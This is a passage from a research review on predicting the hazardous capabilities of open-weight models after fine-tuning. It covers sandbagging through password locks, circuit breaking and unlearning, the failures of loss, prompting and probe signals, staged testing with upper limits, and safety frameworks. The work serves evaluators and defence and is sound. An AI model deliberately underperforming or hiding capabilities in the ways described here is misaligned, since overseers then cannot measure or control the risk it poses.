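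The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher, but often far short of what it could do with the password. When good answers weren't available but someone could judge the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still recovered much of the ability, though less reliably. Evaluators may not have expert solutions to hazardous tasks, so a model's score could fail to rise because the training examples were poor, not because the model lacks the ability.

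*The Elicitation Game* added a more resistant kind of password lock, which uses circuit breaking. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), an ordinary lock changes the model's answers when the password is missing, while circuit breaking also trains the model's internal activations to differ.

Hofstätter and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations as it runs. Steering failed even on multiple-choice questions, where prompting worked on both kinds of locked model. Only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability to write code. An evaluator who checked a prompting method on multiple-choice questions, the usual format for testing hazardous knowledge, could therefore be too confident that it works on longer tasks.

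*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that fine-tuning may recover abilities more easily from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Experiments on password-locked models may therefore make hidden abilities look easier to recover than they are.

### What the cheap signals show

No one appears to have measured loss, prompting and probes on all three kinds of model in the same experiment, so the table combines results from different studies with predictions based on the training methods.

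| Signal | Filtered | Unlearned | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on text from the subject | High (measured) | High, sometimes higher than a filtered model's (measured) | About normal (inferred) |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Scores stay low, especially without answer choices (measured) | Scores stay low (measured for circuit breaking) | Multiple-choice scores recover, but coding may not (measured) |
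| Linear probe | Recognises the subject (measured), but finds few specific facts (inferred) | Finds little if the method scrambled the activations (inferred) | Finds the knowledge unless the lock scrambled the activations (inferred) |

The best evidence on loss comes from two 2026 studies that used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical words and phrases as well as whole documents. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards random values.

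The RMU model needed the least fine-tuning to match an ordinary model's loss on medical text, even though it had appeared to know the least medicine. Before fine-tuning, its loss was much higher than the filtered models'. At the largest size, it needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with medical words removed. Its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

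In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining by regularly training the model to predict medical documents badly, alongside ordinary training on filtered text. The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. The loss column shows how badly each model predicted the correct answers to medical questions, compared with a model pretrained on unfiltered text. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

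| Treatment | Increase in loss before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 |

Judged by loss, the RMU model would have seemed the most resistant, although it recovered about 14 times faster than the model with suppression during pretraining. Loss ranked all four treatments correctly in the smallest models, which had 113 million parameters, so an evaluator who validated it on small models would have wrongly trusted it on larger ones.

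Loss also did not reflect the effect of model size. Suppression during pretraining raised the loss by about the same amount in the smallest and largest models (3.94 and 4.09), but the largest needed five times as much fine-tuning text to recover.

Suppression can greatly raise a model's loss without making the model much slower to recover. In a variant of the experiment, Glarou and Jaggi let pretraining and suppression share the running statistics that guide each update to the weights. This raised one small model's loss on medical papers by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the statistics were separate, but the two models needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover. With shared statistics, nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

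Much of a medical paper is ordinary English, so not knowing the subject should by itself raise a model's loss on the paper only moderately. A loss far above that of a comparable filtered model suggests that someone trained the model against the text, and that the knowledge may be easy to restore. A normal loss on virology papers combined with a very poor score on virology questions would suggest that the model was trained to hide what it knows. Nobody has tested whether either pattern predicts how hazardous a model becomes after fine-tuning.

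Matching an ordinary model's loss is also easier than recovering its knowledge. The filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's table matched an ordinary model's loss after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted fine-tuning after about 300 million tokens. This comparison is loose because the models, subjects and measures differ, but a model could plausibly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learned enough to answer specialist questions.

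Few-shot prompting also gave the wrong ranking of how dangerous models would be after fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 16 solved examples in the prompt, the filtered models scored higher on multiple-choice questions than the circuit-broken ones. After fine-tuning on biology, the order reversed.

The answer choices probably explain part of this, because a model can often guess well without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the choices alone. In a separate test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models scored at chance on that test, slightly below the circuit-broken ones, which matches their order after fine-tuning. An evaluator with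 access to the model's probabilities can run such a test with as little compute as the ordinary one.

There is less evidence on probes. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to distinguish medical words from other words. The filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But when the task was to distinguish neurology text from infectious disease text, the filtered models did noticeably worse. A probe that detects whether a passage is about virology could therefore give a high reading for a model that knows very little virology. To forecast the fine-tuned score, an evaluator would have to train the probe on the specific distinctions the hazardous task requires.

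A linear probe would probably find little hazardous knowledge in a model unlearned with circuit breaking or RMU, even though a few steps of fine-tuning bring that knowledge back. Circuit breaking aims to erase all the information that a linear probe could read, and RMU also disrupts activations on the unwanted subject. A low probe reading could therefore lead an evaluator to mistake an unlearned model for a filtered one. By contrast, the filtering of Evo 2, a genomic model, left information that Wei and colleagues' probes could use.

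Probes should work better on a model with an ordinary lock, since the lock only has to change the model's answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes an exercise in which one team tried to detect models that deliberately underperformed. The researchers tried probes for this behaviour only after the exercise, when they already knew which models were underperforming. They warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the team could have caught the models during the exercise. Even a reliable probe would show only that a model was underperforming on purpose, so an evaluator would still have to measure how much it could do.

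### Fine-tuning on harmless text

A short fine-tuning run on harmless text may separate filtered models from unlearned ones better than any measurement on the unmodified model. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the scores of the models that relied on it rose. Those models could hardly have learned specialist biology from Wikipedia articles that fast, so they must already have had the knowledge.

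Fine-tuning on harmless text needs no hazardous data, unlike a short trial on the hazardous task itself. If the score rises, the low score before training could not be trusted. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless text had more in common with prompt attacks than with fine-tuning on biology. Suppression during pretraining, which was much harder to undo than RMU, might survive harmless fine-tuning but not a determined attacker.

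## From a forecast to a decision to test or release

A developer with a forecast of a model's fine-tuned score must choose between running the full fine-tuning test and releasing the weights without it. If the forecast is too high, the developer pays for an unnecessary test, but if it is too low, the developer may publish a dangerous model and be unable to take it back.

A developer choosing whether to test or release a model needs an upper limit on its fine-tuned score, and has to know how often such limits turn out to be too low. A strong correlation between a signal and fine-tuned scores isn't enough for this, because the size of the errors also depends on how widely the scores are spread. For example, if the correlation across a group of models is 0.95, forecasts will typically miss by about 6 points when the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and by about 8 when it is 26.

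### Capability scores as upper limits

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper limit on risk. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a proxy task, gets the best performance it can from the model on that task, and extrapolates to the original risk. Using measurements on the unmodified model instead of fine-tuning it adds another extrapolation, from those measurements to the performance that fine-tuning would have reached.

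Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, separates what a human adversary could make a model do from what the model might do by itself in unfamiliar situations after release. Fine-tuning by outsiders belongs to the first category. The developer can have a test team stand in for the adversary, and the team's results set an upper limit on the hazard if the team is at least as capable as the adversary. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. The team is weaker than the whole open-source community, but it can use any method the community publishes.

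This argument works only while the model's circumstances stay the same. Redwood Research suggests that developers rerun their evaluations as fine-tuning methods improve, which helps if the model is still on their own servers. A developer that has published the weights can't act on a new evaluation showing that the old limit is out of date. Only the other suggestion, to forecast the improvements, helps such a developer.

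### A worked example

Suppose a developer decides that a fine-tuned score of 60 on some hazardous test would be too dangerous to release, and the cheap signals forecast a score of 48. On earlier models the forecasts had a typical error, or standard deviation, of 6 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

$$U = F + 1.645\,s,$$

where $F$ is the forecast and $s$ is the typical error. The multiplier is 1.645 because 95% of a normal distribution lies below the point that many standard deviations above its mean. Here $U$ is 57.9, so the developer might skip the full test. With a typical error of 8 points, $U$ is 61.2 and the developer should run it. The decision changes at an error of about 7.3 points, although the forecast is 48 throughout.

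The 95% figure also implies a judgement about costs. Let $T$ be the cost of the test, $M$ the expected harm from releasing a model that would score above 60, and $p$ the probability that this model would. If the test reliably catches dangerous models, skipping it makes sense only when

$$p\,M < T.$$

A developer that accepts a 5% chance of a miss treats the harm as 20 times the cost of the test. If the harm is 100 times the cost, the developer should skip the test only if $p$ is below 1%. The 99% limit for a typical error of 6 points is 62.0, so it should run the test after all. If the test costs a few million dollars, that ratio implies an expected harm of a few hundred million, which may not seem high to someone worried about biological weapons.

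The limit applies only to the score that a test like the earlier ones would have produced, and a competent attacker may be able to reach a much higher one.

### Few calibration models, or an unfamiliar one

The developer has to estimate the typical error from models whose fine-tuned scores it already knows. With only a few of these calibration models, the estimate is itself uncertain. For a straight line fitted to $n$ models, the limit becomes

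$$U = F + t_{n-2}\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

Here $x$ is the new model's reading on the signal, the $x_i$ are the calibration models' readings, and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The multiplier $t_{n-2}$ replaces 1.645 and is larger when there are few calibration models. The last term under the square root grows as $x$ moves away from $\bar{x}$. The table uses a forecast of 48 and an estimated typical error of 6 points in every case.

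| Calibration models | Limit for a model with an average reading | Limit for a reading two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5 | 68.9 |
| 8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| 12 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| 30 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

With five or eight calibration models, the developer would have to run the full test whatever the reading. Twelve would be enough to skip it for an average model but not for an unusually strong one. Thirty models from only five families may give a limit closer to the one in the first row than the one in the last.

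The formula works only if the new model follows the same line as the calibration models. An unlearned model can have a very low reading and still recover the suppressed knowledge within a few steps of fine-tuning, and no margin calculated from ordinary models would cover that error. A developer that has tried to suppress a model's hazardous knowledge should either calibrate the signal on models treated the same way or run the full test.

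### Cheap signals first, then a short trial

Testing in stages is a compromise between testing every model fully and relying on forecasts. The evaluator takes quick measurements of every model, gives a short trial fine-tune to those not cleared, and runs the full test only on those still not cleared. At each stage, the evaluator clears a model only if the upper limit of its estimated hazard is below the danger threshold. Misses add up across the stages, so if 5% of the dangerous models that reach each of the first two stages are cleared, almost 10% of dangerous models will never get the full test.

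*TuneAhead* demonstrates the trial stage on ordinary tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different datasets and settings, and scored each result on MMLU. For each run, their predictor used 14 measurements of the dataset and 10 from a trial of 100 training steps, such as how steadily the loss fell. On 370 held-out runs, its typical error was 1.47 points, compared with 3.50 using only the dataset measurements, 3.38 using only the trial measurements, and 6.58 using the model's perplexity on the data. Doubling the length of the trial hardly improved the forecasts.

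The researchers then simulated a rule that gave the full training run only to candidates whose forecast reached a chosen score. The table shows the results for three of the scores they tried.

| Score required | Runs that truly reached it | Computing saved | Successful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 51.6% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 30.3% | 67.4% | 8.7% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 86.2% | 16.0% |

In a hazard screen, a missed success is a dangerous model that goes untested. The rule missed a larger share of successes as they became rarer, which is a concern if dangerous models are also rare. However, the rule had no safety margin. An evaluator could lower the cutoff by 1.645 times the typical error, or about 2.4 points, which would miss fewer dangerous models but require more full tests.

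Errors were larger when the researchers repeated the exercise on other models with fewer runs to learn from. The typical error was 3.75 points on the small Qwen2-0.5B and 5.02 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Llama errors were also far from normally distributed. A normal distribution with the same typical error would put 45% of forecasts within 3 points of the true score, but 73.3% were that close, so the remaining quarter must have had a typical error of about 9 points. An evaluator who assumed a normal distribution would therefore underestimate the chance of a very large error.

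The researchers trained a separate predictor for each base model, and they say a substantially different model may need its own calibration runs. They also forecast which datasets and settings would work well on a given model, whereas a developer wants to know how well a new model would do on a given hazardous task after fine-tuning. Their method might be more useful inside a full fine-tuning test, where a team must choose among many ways of training one model.

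### When a trial adds information

Luo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *TuneAhead*, explain why a trial helps with some tasks and not others. They treat the score from a fine-tuning run as partly random. The average squared error of the best possible forecast then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} + \mathcal{V}_{\text{opt}}(c), \qquad \mathcal{V}_{\text{opt}}(c) \gtrsim K c^{-\alpha}.$$

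$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ is the irreducible part, which would remain even if the forecaster had watched the whole training run. $\mathcal{V}_{\text{opt}}(c)$ is the reducible part, which shrinks as the trial length $c$ increases. $K$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks. The second formula limits how fast the uncertainty can fall late in training, under certain assumptions about how training settles down. Luo and colleagues also use it as an approximate curve.

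Suppose the irreducible part is 9 and the reducible part is 55 after a short trial. The total is 64, so the typical error is 8 points, and the model in the worked example would need the full test. If $\alpha$ is 1, doubling the length of the trial halves the reducible part and lowers the typical error to about 6, which is low enough to skip the test. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the same improvement takes a trial ten times as long. If all 64 were irreducible, a longer trial would not reduce the error.

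Luo and colleagues describe three regimes of predictability:

- In the static-sufficient regime, facts about the model and data that are available before training already determine most of the result. Judging whether film reviews are positive or negative is an example.
- In the dynamic-critical regime, the result is predictable in principle, but the useful evidence appears only after a good deal of training. School mathematics and complex coding are examples.
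- In the noise-dominant regime, the irreducible part is so large that neither more measurements nor longer trials help much. Tasks with unreliable labels are typical.

A trial can improve the forecast only if it provides information about the final score that the static signals lack. To test the theory, Luo and colleagues ran each task 1,500 times at each trial length and measured how much the results varied. The variation shrank quickly in the first regime, slowly in the second and hardly at all in the third. This supports the general pattern, but they used the variation between runs as a stand-in for forecast error. They also warn that a task may change regime with a different model family or training method. Running a hazardous task 1,500 times would be impractical, so an evaluator would have to guess its regime from similar harmless tasks.

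Troubleshooting an experiment or completing a long hacking exercise is probably closer to school mathematics than to sorting film reviews, so a very short trial could be misleading. It is less clear which of the two multiple-choice knowledge tests resemble. In *TuneAhead*, adding the trial to the dataset measurements cut the prediction error on MMLU by more than half, so the dataset measurements alone were not sufficient there.

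This theory omits two features of hazardous fine-tuning. Squared error treats a forecast 10 points too low the same as one 10 points too high, but a developer should worry much more about the first. An attacker can also repeat a run and keep the best result. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will average about 4.6 points above the mean. Randomness therefore makes the forecast less certain and raises the score that the developer needs to forecast.

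Safety measurements are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety results for 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models often changed substantially with the randomness of the model's answers, the fine-tuning data and the length of training. Evaluators should therefore score each calibration model several times, or errors in those scores will look like errors in the signal.

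### A study that would validate a signal

A convincing study would fine-tune many models on the same hazardous-task proxies, with the same stated attack budget for each. The researchers would record every signal before fine-tuning, and ideally publish the forecasts, so nobody could choose the best probe layer or prompt after seeing the results. They would then fit the forecast on some model families and test it on the others.

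They would also need a baseline forecast from general capability alone, using ordinary benchmark scores or the number of parameters. A signal that predicts fine-tuned virology scores only because stronger models are better at everything adds nothing to a number the developer has already published. The helpful-only score is another baseline the signal should beat. The study should include filtered and unlearned models and report their results separately.

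The main result should be how often and by how much the fine-tuned score exceeded the upper limit, along with the correlation. Estimating the failure rate precisely takes many models. If 59 independent held-out models all stay below their 95% limits, researchers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is under 5%. With no failures among only 20 models, the rate could still be as high as about 14%.

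If each test used the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, 59 tests would cost at least $59 million in computing alone. A first study would therefore need smaller models and a much smaller budget per test, and it would validate the signal only for attackers with that budget. It could still show whether any signal predicts hazard better than general capability does. A few expensive tests on larger models could then show whether the prediction errors grow with scale.

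No published study appears to have used measurements on unmodified models to predict how well they would perform hazardous tasks after fine-tuning. Che and colleagues attacked 65 models, all derived from one original. Zeng and colleagues compared 50 variants, but on harmless tasks. OpenAI published its full test for only one release.

### What codes and frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. These rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). One way to comply is to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

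The Code's safety chapter has an appendix on model evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, avoid underestimating the model and match the capabilities of likely misusers. Examples include fine-tuning, tools and prompt engineering. Since anyone who might misuse an open-weight model can fine-tune it, a developer that signed the Code would have difficulty defending an evaluation of such a model without fine-tuning. A forecast from measurements on the unmodified model would probably not count as state-of-the-art elicitation either, but it could help decide when to do the elicitation. Staged testing would fit well with METR's (2025) example framework based on the Code, which sets trigger points for lighter and full evaluations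 and includes safety margins.

The Code also seems to accept one kind of forecast already. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must bring in independent evaluators unless no qualified ones are available or they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the evidence for similarity. This amounts to a forecast from general capability, so a filtered model and an unlearned one could count as similar.

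At least 12 companies had also published or announced their own safety frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025). They found that the frameworks lacked clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for linking a model's capabilities to those levels. Without an agreed danger threshold, like the 60 in the worked example, a developer can't use even a very accurate forecast to decide whether to release a model.

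OpenAI has gone further in testing fine-tuned models than critics say its rules require. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the second version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Four months after issuing that version, OpenAI published its fine-tuning test of gpt-oss. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

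OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it becomes available outside the company, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An upper limit on a model's score after fine-tuning could be part of a safety case. But OpenAI also uses sandboxing and monitoring, which it can't apply to weights that other people run.

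Tse and colleagues give the most specific guidance for open-weight models. They ask developers to forecast, before development, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They would allow full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the base model and versions that others might maliciously fine-tune. Models in the next risk zone would get a staged or restricted release, and developers would suspend the release of any model that crossed a red line.

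Their framework sets the safety margin by judgement, without a formula, based on the deployment environment, who might misuse the model, what the model can do and how well society could withstand the harm. Potential misusers range from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. Since groups with fewer resources can use what a better-resourced group publishes, a forecast should assume the budget of the best-resourced group that might plausibly share its fine-tuned model.

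Tse and colleagues want a lower danger threshold for open-weight models. A developer that forecasts the fine-tuned score directly has already accounted for part of that reduction and should not subtract that part again. It would still need a margin because it can't monitor use of the released model or recall the weights.

OpenAI's leaders want common safety standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with the limits based on perplexity alongside other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but this use differs from predicting hazard after fine-tuning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss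 many gains from fine-tuning, because those too come after the measurement. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
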